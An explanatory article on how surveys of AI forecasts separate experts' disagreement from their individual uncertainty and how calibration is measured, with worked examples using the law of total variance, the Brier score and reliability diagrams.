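# Consensus, confidence and calibration in forecasts of AI outcomes

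## What are consensus, confidence and calibration?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how capable AI systems will become, how widely people will use them and what effects they will have. Readers often confuse three properties of these forecasts. Consensus means that different forecasters give similar central forecasts. Confidence is how extreme a probability, or how narrow a range, an individual forecaster gives. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what then happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A group of forecasters can have one of these properties without the other two.

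*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked what percentage of U.S. ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and in 2030. Vehicles count only if they need no human intervention while driving themselves, but they may be limited to certain areas or conditions. Suppose four panels of five people answer the question for 2030. The panels and their numbers are invented. Each person gives a central forecast, which they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, and then a range. They see a 50% chance that the true figure is inside the range, a 25% chance that it is below and a 25% chance that it is above.

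| Forecaster | Agreed and sure | Agreed and unsure | Divided and sure | Divided and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% (21–25) | 23% (10–43) | 5% (3–7) | 5% (1–18) |
| 2 | 24% (22–26) | 24% (11–44) | 12% (10–14) | 12% (4–30) |
| 3 | 25% (23–27) | 25% (12–45) | 25% (23–27) | 25% (12–45) |
| 4 | 26% (24–28) | 26% (13–46) | 45% (43–47) | 45% (26–66) |
| 5 | 27% (25–29) | 27% (14–47) | 70% (68–72) | 70% (48–85) |

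The central forecasts show how much consensus a panel has. In the two agreed panels, they lie within four percentage points of one another. In the two divided panels, they run from 5%, where driverless rides are still rare, to 70%, where they are the normal way to hail a car. The width of each person's range shows how confident that person is. Everyone in the sure panels gives a range four points wide, while the ranges in the unsure panels are between 17 and 40 points wide. Forecaster 3 gives the same answer in the agreed-and-sure panel as in the divided-and-sure one, so a reader can't tell from that answer alone whether the other four people share it.

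Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, a reprint of a 1987 article, drew the same four combinations for three imaginary forecasters. Other researchers had been using the spread of inflation forecasts across a survey to measure how uncertain the forecasters were. Zarnowitz and Lambros objected that this assumed a link between disagreement and uncertainty that should be tested by measurement. They did expect a run of successful forecasts to narrow each person's range and bring the central forecasts closer together, and a run of failures to do the opposite. Panels would then tend to be either agreed and sure or divided and unsure. This is a hypothesis about how forecasters behave and does not follow from the definitions.

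Zarnowitz and Lambros also noted that the term "consensus forecast" can mislead, because people often use it for the average of any survey, however far apart the answers are. In that usage, even the divided panels above have a consensus.

### Why calibration needs outcomes

A reader can get consensus and confidence from the table years before 2030, but can check calibration only once the true figure is known. Suppose it turns out to be 41%. All ten ranges in the agreed-and-sure and divided-and-sure panels miss it. All five ranges in the agreed-and-unsure panel contain it, as do two of the five in the divided-and-unsure panel.

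One outcome is not enough to conclude that the agreed-and-unsure panel was well calibrated or that the sure panels were overconfident. A range with a 50% chance of containing the truth should miss half the time, so a miss is not in itself a mistake. Five nearly identical ranges that contain the same outcome are closer to one success than to five.

A long record of forecasts helps show whether a confident forecaster is overconfident. Suppose a forecaster answers 40 questions with narrow ranges, each meant to have a 50% chance of containing the truth. If 20 of the ranges contain it, the forecaster is calibrated and the narrowness was justified. If only 8 do, the forecaster is overconfident, because the ranges were too narrow for the forecaster's accuracy. A second forecaster gives wide ranges, also meant to contain the truth half the time, and 36 out of 40 do. This forecaster is underconfident,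 despite capturing the truth more often, and could have given much narrower ranges. So narrow ranges alone do not show that a forecaster is overconfident.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, statisticians who work on weather forecasts, define a forecasting method as calibrated if events assigned probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p* (*Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, 2004). Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery add in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007) that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas sharpness, meaning how concentrated a forecast is, depends only on the forecasts. When a forecast is a range, confidence means sharpness. In principle one could compare a forecast with the true probabilities, but nobody ever observes those, so one has to compare it with outcomes.

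Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Gneiting and colleagues imagine an expert meteorologist who studies the current state of the atmosphere each day and a "climatological" forecaster who ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every time. The day's conditions vary with a variance of 1, and the weather varies around those conditions with a variance of 1 as well. The expert's forecast therefore has a variance of 1 and the climatological forecast a variance of 2, which makes it about 1.4 times as wide. Over many days both forecasters' probabilities match the observed frequencies, but the expert's forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and colleagues advise aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a recent paper on machine-learning predictions,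 also warns that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative and that sharp forecasts should not be trusted unless they are calibrated.

A few forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known. For example, someone who thinks a milestone is more likely to arrive by 2030 than by 2035 has made a mistake whatever happens. But a forecaster can avoid all such contradictions and still be badly calibrated.

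### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest form is the probability of an event. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven mathematical problems in 2000. With a yes-or-no question, confidence is the forecast's distance from 50%. A person can be sure that 50% is the right forecast, as most people are for a coin toss, but that forecast expresses no confidence, in the sense used here, about which way the event will go. People with low confidence also can't disagree by much on such a question. If they all answer between 40% and 60%, they are at most 20 percentage points apart, so a widely split panel must include someone who is fairly confident. Forecasts of quantities have no such limit, which is why the divided-and-unsure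 panel in the table can be as far apart as it is.

Forecasters usually predict a quantity by giving percentiles. The 25th percentile is the value that a forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. The 50th, or median, is the central forecast, and the 75th is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below. The ranges in the table run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Some questions ask only for a single best estimate, so readers can measure consensus from the answers but not confidence.

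A percentage in a forecast can be a quantity or a probability, and even specialists sometimes confuse the two. Forecasting that 25% of rides will be driverless is different from giving a 25% chance that driverless rides will catch on. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of their panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, and at first reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. But someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" has predicted a share of votes, and would answer 30% whether nearly certain of that share or hardly sure of it. The organizers later reworded the result.

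Forecasts of dates take a third form, the year by which something has a 50% chance of having happened. The forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by that year as to happen later or never, so the year is not a prediction of when it will occur. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, obtained these years in two ways. They asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the probability at fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In both cases they fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves across people, and took the year in which the average curve reached 50%. The two wordings should yield the same curve, but people given fixed horizons give systematically later dates, and Grace and colleagues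 do not know which wording is more accurate.

Some date questions add a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a two-part question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, supposing that it happens. If a forecaster answers 60% and then gives 2050 as the median year, they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 60%, or 30%. Their overall chance reaches 50% only much later, because 50% is five-sixths of 60%. A headline that reads "AGI expected by 2050" would drop the condition and make the forecaster sound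 far more confident than they were.

### What a published median leaves out

Reports on surveys usually lead with the median forecast, which is 25% in all four panels above. The newspaper headline "Experts expect a quarter of rides to be driverless by 2030" would describe each panel correctly, but readers could not tell from it whether the experts agreed or whether any of them was sure.

A range printed beside the median helps only if the reader knows what the range measures. Suppose the newspaper prints "25% (12–45%)". In the divided-and-sure panel, 12% and 45% mark the middle half of the five central forecasts, so the range measures disagreement among people who each have little doubt. In the agreed-and-unsure panel, they are the median lower end and the median upper end of the five members' own ranges, so the range measures a typical member's doubt, and the members hardly disagree. In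 the divided-and-unsure panel, both methods give 12–45%.

Published charts show several kinds of range. In one chart by Murphy and colleagues, the bands show how much the experts' central forecasts differ, with a note that they are not confidence intervals. Grace and colleagues take the bars around each milestone from the average curve, so the bars combine each respondent's uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. Elsewhere they plot a band that shows how precisely the survey estimates the average answer. That band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, as they point out, and not because respondents agreed more. A large enough survey can estimate a profession's average forecast to within a year or two even when its members disagree deeply.

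### What "uncontroversial" can mean

People call a prediction uncontroversial in several senses, and the two panels whose members agree are enough to distinguish them. Nobody in either panel would object to the claim that more than a tenth of U.S. ride-hailing trips will be driverless in 2030, because every central forecast is well above 10%. But the absence of objections is weak evidence of what anyone believes, because people can let a claim pass without giving a number or thinking much about it.

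The claim is also uncontroversial in a stronger sense, since everyone within each panel would give it a similar probability. That probability would be above 99% in the agreed-and-sure panel. In the agreed-and-unsure panel it would be somewhere between 75% and 85%, because 10% lies at or just below the bottom of each person's range. These five people agree that the claim is likely but has a real chance of being false. If it did turn out false, they would have been less wrong than anyone who had heard only that the experts were unanimous. Five people who all give an event a 50% probability agree just as fully, even though none of them can tell whether it will happen.

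Only when everyone gives a number close to 0% or 100% does "uncontroversial" amount to a claim of near certainty.

### Who forecasts AI, and in which surveys

AI researchers know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues note that their expertise is in AI, not forecasting. Superforecasters are people whose predictions scored as highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Most of them ranked in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament run by a U.S. intelligence research agency. Economists forecast how AI will affect growth, jobs and productivity, as in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Leaders of AI companies mostly make their predictions in essays and interviews, often without giving a probability. People who work on AI safety study how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Many of them take seriously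 the idea that AI will automate AI research and cause a surge in capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the AI Digest survey helps to track this outlook. Members of the public take part mainly as a comparison group.

Much of the evidence comes from three series of surveys. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the organizers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could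 persuade one another, and whether forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions tended to share a particular view of the long run.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly for at least three years. Its first three rounds drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organizers reward accuracy under scoring rules that make it best for participants to answer honestly. LEAP defines "expert" more broadly than the AI Impacts surveys do. Murphy and colleagues include computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, and weight the four groups equally, so LEAP's median expert forecast is not the median forecast of AI researchers.

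## How is disagreement separated from uncertainty?

A reader can compare the central forecasts and ranges of a five-person panel by eye. A survey with hundreds of respondents needs a calculation, for which statisticians use the law of total variance. It splits the total spread of views, measured as variance, into a part due to each person's own doubt and a part due to differences between people. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

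Suppose each forecaster gives a full probability distribution for some quantity. Pick a forecaster at random, then draw an outcome at random from that person's distribution. Repeating this many times produces a pooled distribution, which contains every view on the panel in proportion. Let forecaster *i* have mean *mᵢ* and variance *sᵢ²*, and let *M* be the average of all the means. The distance of an outcome *Y* from *M* has two parts:

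*Y* − *M* = (*Y* − *mᵢ*) + (*mᵢ* − *M*)

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2(*Y* − *mᵢ*)(*mᵢ* − *M*). The cross term averages to zero, because the outcomes drawn from forecaster *i* fall above and below *mᵢ* in a way that cancels out. Averaging the rest over outcomes and then over forecasters leaves:

total variance = average of *sᵢ²* + average of (*mᵢ* − *M*)²

The average of *sᵢ²* measures within-forecaster uncertainty. It would be zero if everyone were certain, even if they disagreed. The average of (*mᵢ* − *M*)² measures disagreement between forecasters, and would be zero if they all had the same mean, however unsure they were.

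The four invented ride-hailing panels show how to read the result. The figures below are approximate because they assume that each central forecast is a mean and each range covers the middle half of a bell curve.

| Panel | Variance within forecasters | Variance between forecasters | Total standard deviation | Share within forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and sure | 9 | 2 | 3 points | 81% |
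| Agreed and unsure | 598 | 2 | 25 points | over 99% |
| Divided and sure | 9 | 558 | 24 points | 2% |
| Divided and unsure | 552 | 558 | 33 points | 50% |

A reader needs both the total variance and the share of it that lies within forecasters. The agreed-and-unsure and divided-and-sure panels have almost the same total, so the total alone cannot distinguish people who share the same doubts from people who are each sure of something different. The share alone can also mislead. It is 81% in the agreed-and-sure panel, but only because the forecasters' disagreement is even smaller than their very small doubts.

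### A worked example

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of U.S. economic growth in 2030. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8.0% if it happens, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. A gives slower progress a 60% chance and expects growth of 2.0% in that case, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance, with expected growth of 6.0% and a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and slower progress a 90% chance, with expected growth of 2.4% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

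A's overall mean is 0.4 × 8.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 4.4%, and B's is 2.76%. The law of total variance also works for a single person, with scenarios in place of forecasters. A's variance within the scenarios averages 0.54, and the gap between the two scenario means adds 8.64, for a total of 9.18. B's total is 1.57. The two forecasters' total variances average 5.38. Their overall means each lie 0.82 points from the midpoint, so the variance between forecasters is 0.82², or 0.67. The combined variance is therefore 6.05, about 89% of it within forecasters.

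A and B disagree sharply about AI, but disagreement accounts for only a ninth of the variance. Most of the rest comes from A, whose forecast is split between a boom and ordinary growth. The within-forecaster term is an average, so it doesn't show that A's variance is almost six times B's. Squaring also exaggerates the gap between uncertainty and disagreement. Their ratio is eight to one in variance but about three to one in standard deviations, with typical uncertainty at 2.3 points and disagreement at 0.8.

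Karger and colleagues split the variance into four parts, separating the scenarios first and the forecasters second. Their method uses the panel's pooled mean for each scenario, whereas the calculation above uses each forecaster's own mean, so the shares differ slightly. By their method, about 86% of the variance in this example lies within forecasters and 14% between them.

### An even split among AI experts

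On the real ride-hailing question, the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel most resemble the invented panel that is both divided and unsure. Half of their central forecasts for 2030 lie between 10% and 40%, and the median expert's own range runs from 8% to 35%. Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of the variance to uncertainty within forecasters and 47% to disagreement between them. Across all the questions in the first three surveys that asked for ranges, uncertainty accounts for 49% and disagreement for 51%.

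Separating disagreement from uncertainty requires a whole distribution from each panelist, but panelists give only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to these three points. They use a beta distribution when the quantity has both a floor and a ceiling, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it has only one of these. They then average the curves, using the survey weights, to get the pooled distribution. Half of each panelist's probability lies outside the stated range, where the analysts have to assume the curve's shape. Variance depends heavily on these tails, so the exact shares attributed to disagreement and uncertainty depend on that assumption too.

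Simpler measures also suggest an even split, so it does not appear to come from the curve-fitting. For the percentage of U.S. work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts runs from 9% to 30%. The experts' own ranges have a median lower end of 9% and a median upper end of 28%. These two spreads are almost the same size, and measuring them requires no assumption about tails. With the fitted curves, 53% of the variance is within forecasters.

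The within-forecaster share of the variance differs by question, forecast year and group. On work hours, it falls from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the total standard deviation rises from 5.7 points to 22. The experts are less sure about the later year, and their disagreement grows even faster than their uncertainty. On the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement accounts for 59% of the variance for 2030. Members of the public disagree more, relative to their own uncertainty, than the experts do, with only 37% of the variance within forecasters across all questions.

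### Forecasts of AI's economic effects

Karger and colleagues applied the same idea to the U.S. economy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours to complete on average. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", who work at AI companies or on AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

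Participants forecast growth, employment, inequality and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They first gave an overall forecast, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and they estimated the probability of each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. For the main outcomes, participants gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, but only the 50th for the slow and moderate scenarios.

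Karger and colleagues therefore had to work out each person's distribution for slow and moderate progress combined by removing the rapid scenario from the overall forecast. Sometimes what remained was not a possible distribution. For example, a person might expect growth of 2.5% overall, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but give a 20% chance to a rapid scenario in which growth averages 6.5%. That average is 4 points above the overall mean, so the rapid scenario alone adds at least 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 to the variance, which should total only 1. Either such forecasts are inconsistent or the fitted curve describes them badly. Karger and colleagues excluded them, which removed between 22% and 42% of the public's forecasts, depending on the question, between 10% and 30% of the AI experts' and at most 17% of the superforecasters'. For economists, the main text gives 11% to 21% and the appendix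 table gives 6% to 16%. Overall ranges that are too narrow are a typical cause, so excluding these forecasts may make the remaining forecasters look less sure than the full sample was.

The table shows the percentage of the variance that comes from disagreement between forecasters. The rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

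| Outcome | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 16% | 15% | 11% | 18% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 20% | 32% | 19% | 30% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 12% | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 40% | 62% | 26% | 41% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2030 | 14% | 17% | 19% | 17% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2050 | 19% | 18% | 29% | 23% |

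The forecasters largely agree about growth in 2030, but each is uncertain. Across the economists and AI experts combined, 84% of the variance comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. The middle half of their central forecasts runs from 2.0% to 3.0%, but the median expert's 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.0% and 4.1%, a range from near-stagnation to a boom.

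Disagreement accounts for a larger share of the variance in forecasts for 2050 than for 2030 in every group and for all three outcomes. The largest change is in the AI experts' forecasts of labor force participation. Disagreement makes up 62% of their variance for 2050, compared with 26% for superforecasters. The AI experts' share is higher because they disagree with each other much more, while individuals in both groups are about equally uncertain. The total standard deviation is 6.9 points for the AI experts and 4.9 for the superforecasters. Applying the shares to these totals gives a typical individual uncertainty of 4.2 points in both groups, and disagreement of 5.4 points among the AI experts and 2.5 among the superforecasters. Both groups are small, so a few unusual answers could change these figures noticeably.

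Disagreement's share is much smaller in most of these forecasts than in the 49/51 split from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, probably in large part because the questions differ. The survey prominently displayed decades of GDP growth history, and Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on it too heavily. A shared starting point like this can bring central forecasts closer together without making anyone more certain. No comparable record exists for driverless rides or AI-discovered drugs. The two surveys also asked for different percentiles and cleaned their data differently, so the shares are not strictly comparable.

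### What clustered forecasts can hide

The overall forecasts look moderate partly because most participants think rapid progress is unlikely. Economists give it a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast of growth in 2030 is 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress is rapid. Weighted at 14%, that difference of 0.8 percentage points moves an overall forecast by only about 0.1 points. A group can therefore agree closely on the overall figure while being very unsure what rapid progress would bring.

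Karger and colleagues find this pattern. In the economists' pooled distribution for growth in 2030, the middle 80% runs from 0.7% to 4.6% overall and from 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress. The standard deviation is a third larger in the rapid scenario. The contrast is greater for labor force participation, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 58.3% overall and 55.0% under rapid progress, but the middle 80% of the pooled distribution under rapid progress runs from about 45% to 65%. That range extends from no decline to tens of millions of people having left the workforce.

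Learning which scenario will happen would remove little of this doubt. Differences between the scenarios account for only 5% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, compared with 89% in the example of A and B. The economists expect the ranges of possible growth rates to overlap heavily across scenarios. They often write that new technologies take decades to affect productivity, citing electricity and personal computers.

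### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

People might disagree about AI's economic effects because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about AI progress. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite. In the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about what happens within a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for 0.3%.

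A comparison with another sample supports the same conclusion. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its experts gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% among Karger and colleagues' own experts. But the panel's median forecast of growth in 2030 was 2.7%, close to the other group's 2.5%.

The method counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two people who both imagine "rapid progress" may have different technology in mind, for example if one expects capable robots and the other only capable software. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the effect is small because the written explanations describe fairly similar futures. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, since a quarter of economists give slow progress a probability below 17% and another quarter give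 it 60% or more. This can't matter much for growth in 2030, because the median forecasts in the two scenarios are 2.0% and 2.6%. Moving 40 percentage points of probability from one scenario to the other changes an overall forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The forecasts for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Two people who agree about 2030 can still expect very different AI progress over the following twenty years, and the analysis counts that difference as disagreement about economic effects. This may partly explain why the AI experts are so divided over labor force participation in 2050.

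### Why disagreement is a poor stand-in for uncertainty

Economists used disagreement to measure uncertainty because most of their surveys collected only central forecasts. Zarnowitz and Lambros tested the practice with a U.S. survey that also asked for probability distributions. They found that the spread of central forecasts tended to understate how unsure individual forecasters were.

In a 2010 article, *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng split each forecaster's error into an individual part and a common shock, such as a financial crisis, that throws everyone's forecast off by the same amount. Disagreement reflects only the individual part, because a shock that nobody can foresee does not push the central forecasts apart. A sensible forecaster still allows for such shocks by giving a wider range. In this model, forecasters' uncertainty equals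 their disagreement plus the variance they expect from common shocks.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points for individual errors and 1.5 points for common shocks. Total uncertainty is then about 1.6 points, and disagreement accounts for a tenth of the variance. If the economy becomes more turbulent and the standard deviation of common shocks doubles, uncertainty rises to about 3 points while disagreement stays at 0.5. Disagreement is a useful stand-in for uncertainty only while common shocks are small or steady. It is less reliable for distant forecasts because common shocks have more time to accumulate.

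Many such shocks could affect AI forecasts. A research breakthrough, a war that cuts off the supply of chips or a strict new law could shift many outcomes at once. In the combined expert forecasts of growth in 2030, the standard deviation is 0.6 points for disagreement and 1.4 points for individual uncertainty, so using disagreement to measure uncertainty would understate it by more than half. For labor force participation in 2050, the same measure would make the AI experts appear twice as unsure as the superforecasters, although the typical members of both groups are equally unsure.

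Adding the two terms together can also overstate the uncertainty of a combined forecast. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) considers this problem from the standpoint of a policy maker who has several expert forecasts. Suppose that A and B are each right about the typical size of their own errors, so that their squared errors average 5.38. The average of their two central forecasts has a lower expected squared error because their individual errors partly cancel. It is 5.38 minus the variance between them, 0.67, which is 4.70. But the variance of the pooled distribution is 5.38 plus 0.67, or 6.05, which is too large by twice the variance between the forecasters.

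Murphy and colleagues and Karger and colleagues both accept this, and present their pooled distributions as descriptions of expert opinion, not as the most accurate forecasts available. Krüger (2024) extends several results about this kind of pooling from squared errors to a broad family of scoring methods in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, and finds that disagreement has important effects on the pool's performance.

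### Reporting the two spreads separately

Surveys that ask when AI will reach some milestone face the same problem. The average curve from the 2023 AI Impacts survey pools individual forecasts, so it might rise gently because thousands of people are unsure or because two groups are confident in different dates. Adamczewski (2024) argues in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that surveys should publish both how much respondents disagree and how unsure each one is.

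In the survey, the average curve for full automation of labor (the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people) reaches 50% in about 2110. But when Adamczewski looked at the individual curves for 2080 and 2100, many were close to 0% and many others close to 100%. Many researchers were therefore confident but disagreed with each other, which a reader who saw only an average near 50% could mistake for uncertainty.

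The narrow band around the survey's average curve shows only how precise that average is. Adamczewski would replace it with a band that contains the middle half of the individual curves. A band containing 95% of them would cover almost the whole chart.

Adamczewski's suggested summary combines this question with a similar one about when machines will be able to do every task. The median expert gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The gap between these dates shows uncertainty. The summary shows disagreement by also giving the range for the middle half of experts, which is 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103. Adamczewski is very confident that showing the range of answers is an improvement, but has little confidence in using the median rather than the average for the main curve. The median curve may not match any expert's view,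 and where experts are split into two camps, it mostly follows the larger one.

Some apparent disagreement comes from how questions are worded. When the survey asked about the next 20 years, the median estimate was a 30% chance of machines that can do every task and a 2% chance of machines that can do every occupation, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Different experts answered each version, so combining their answers makes them seem to disagree more than if they had all been asked the same question. Adamczewski notes that it may be more accurate to call their opinions unstable than to say they disagree.

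The variance calculation has the same weakness, because it counts any difference between two answers as a difference of opinion. Murphy and colleagues found that participants had read a question about AI in school classrooms in opposite ways, and excluded the question from their analysis. A misunderstanding like this adds to the measured disagreement if nobody notices it.

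## How is calibration measured?

Suppose a forecaster has answered 100 yes-or-no questions that have since been settled. The forecaster gave 50 of the events a 90% chance, and 40 of them happened. The forecaster gave the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 happened. This example is enough to illustrate the main methods of measuring calibration, many of which come from weather forecasting.

### The reliability diagram

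A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. Each point represents all the forecasts that gave the same probability. The horizontal axis shows that probability, and the vertical axis shows the share of those events that happened. The forecaster above has one point at 30% across and 30% up, and another at 90% across and 80% up.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. In this example the 30% forecasts lie on it, but the 90% forecasts lie ten percentage points below it, so the forecaster was overconfident at 90%. Overconfidence at the low end puts points above the diagonal, for example when 20% of the events given a 10% chance happen. Overconfidence therefore makes the line through the points flatter than the diagonal, and underconfidence makes it steeper. If all the points lie below the diagonal, the forecaster expects too many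 events to happen.

Forecasts take many values, such as 62%, 67% and 71%, and each may occur only once, so analysts usually group them into bins, such as 60–70%. The resulting calibration curve can depend on the bins they choose. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got three very different curves.

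Dimitriadis and colleagues' alternative assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighboring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. In one method's rain forecasts for Niamey, this put everything from about 40% to 81% into a single group, in which it rained 48% of the time, so a forecast of 80% meant no more than a forecast of 40%. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance. They compute the band by simulating many sets of outcomes in which the stated probabilities are correct.

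### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The forecaster's total is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 19, so the average over 100 questions is 0.19.

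In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this average into three parts. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. Suppose the forecaster gives probability *zⱼ* to a fraction *wⱼ* of the questions, and a share *fⱼ* of those events happen. Then:

Brier score = sum of *wⱼ*(*fⱼ* − *zⱼ*)² − sum of *wⱼ*(*fⱼ* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

In the example, 55 of the 100 events happened, so *b* is 0.55.

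| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.90)² + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.30)² | 0.005 |
| Discrimination | How far the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate | 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.55)² + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.55)² | 0.0625 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | How hard the questions are for someone who knows only the base rate | 0.55 × 0.45 | 0.2475 |

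Discrimination improves the score, so it is subtracted: 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. If the forecaster had said 80% instead of 90%, the score would have fallen only to 0.185. To do much better, the forecaster would need to know more about which events would happen.

Suppose someone else had answered 55% to every question. Their reliability diagram would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal, so their miscalibration would be zero. But their discrimination would also be zero, and their Brier score would be 0.2475. Like the weather forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day, they would be perfectly calibrated but tell us nothing about which events will happen, so the first forecaster is much more useful despite being less well calibrated.

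The opposite problem occurred in Niamey. A leading European weather model scored 0.266, worse than both a constant forecast of the base rate (0.244) and a simpler method based on past rainfall (0.234). The weather model had better discrimination than the simpler method, at 0.044 against 0.032, but miscalibration added 0.066 to its score. Without miscalibration, the weather model would have scored 0.200 and the simpler method 0.212.

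That correction is judged on the same outcomes used to make it, so it would probably work less well on new forecasts. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), a machine-learning paper, gives this warning about small samples. It also compares the parts only within a single set of questions, because base-rate uncertainty differs between sets. If only 5% of events happen, someone who always forecasts 5% scores 0.0475, far better than 0.19, without knowing anything about the individual questions.

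### Why proper scoring rules reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by stating a probability they don't believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score than the honest one. The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose someone believes an event has probability *p* but states *x*. The expected score is:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

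The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *x* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 90% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

If the penalty were the distance between the probability and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, forecasters could lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

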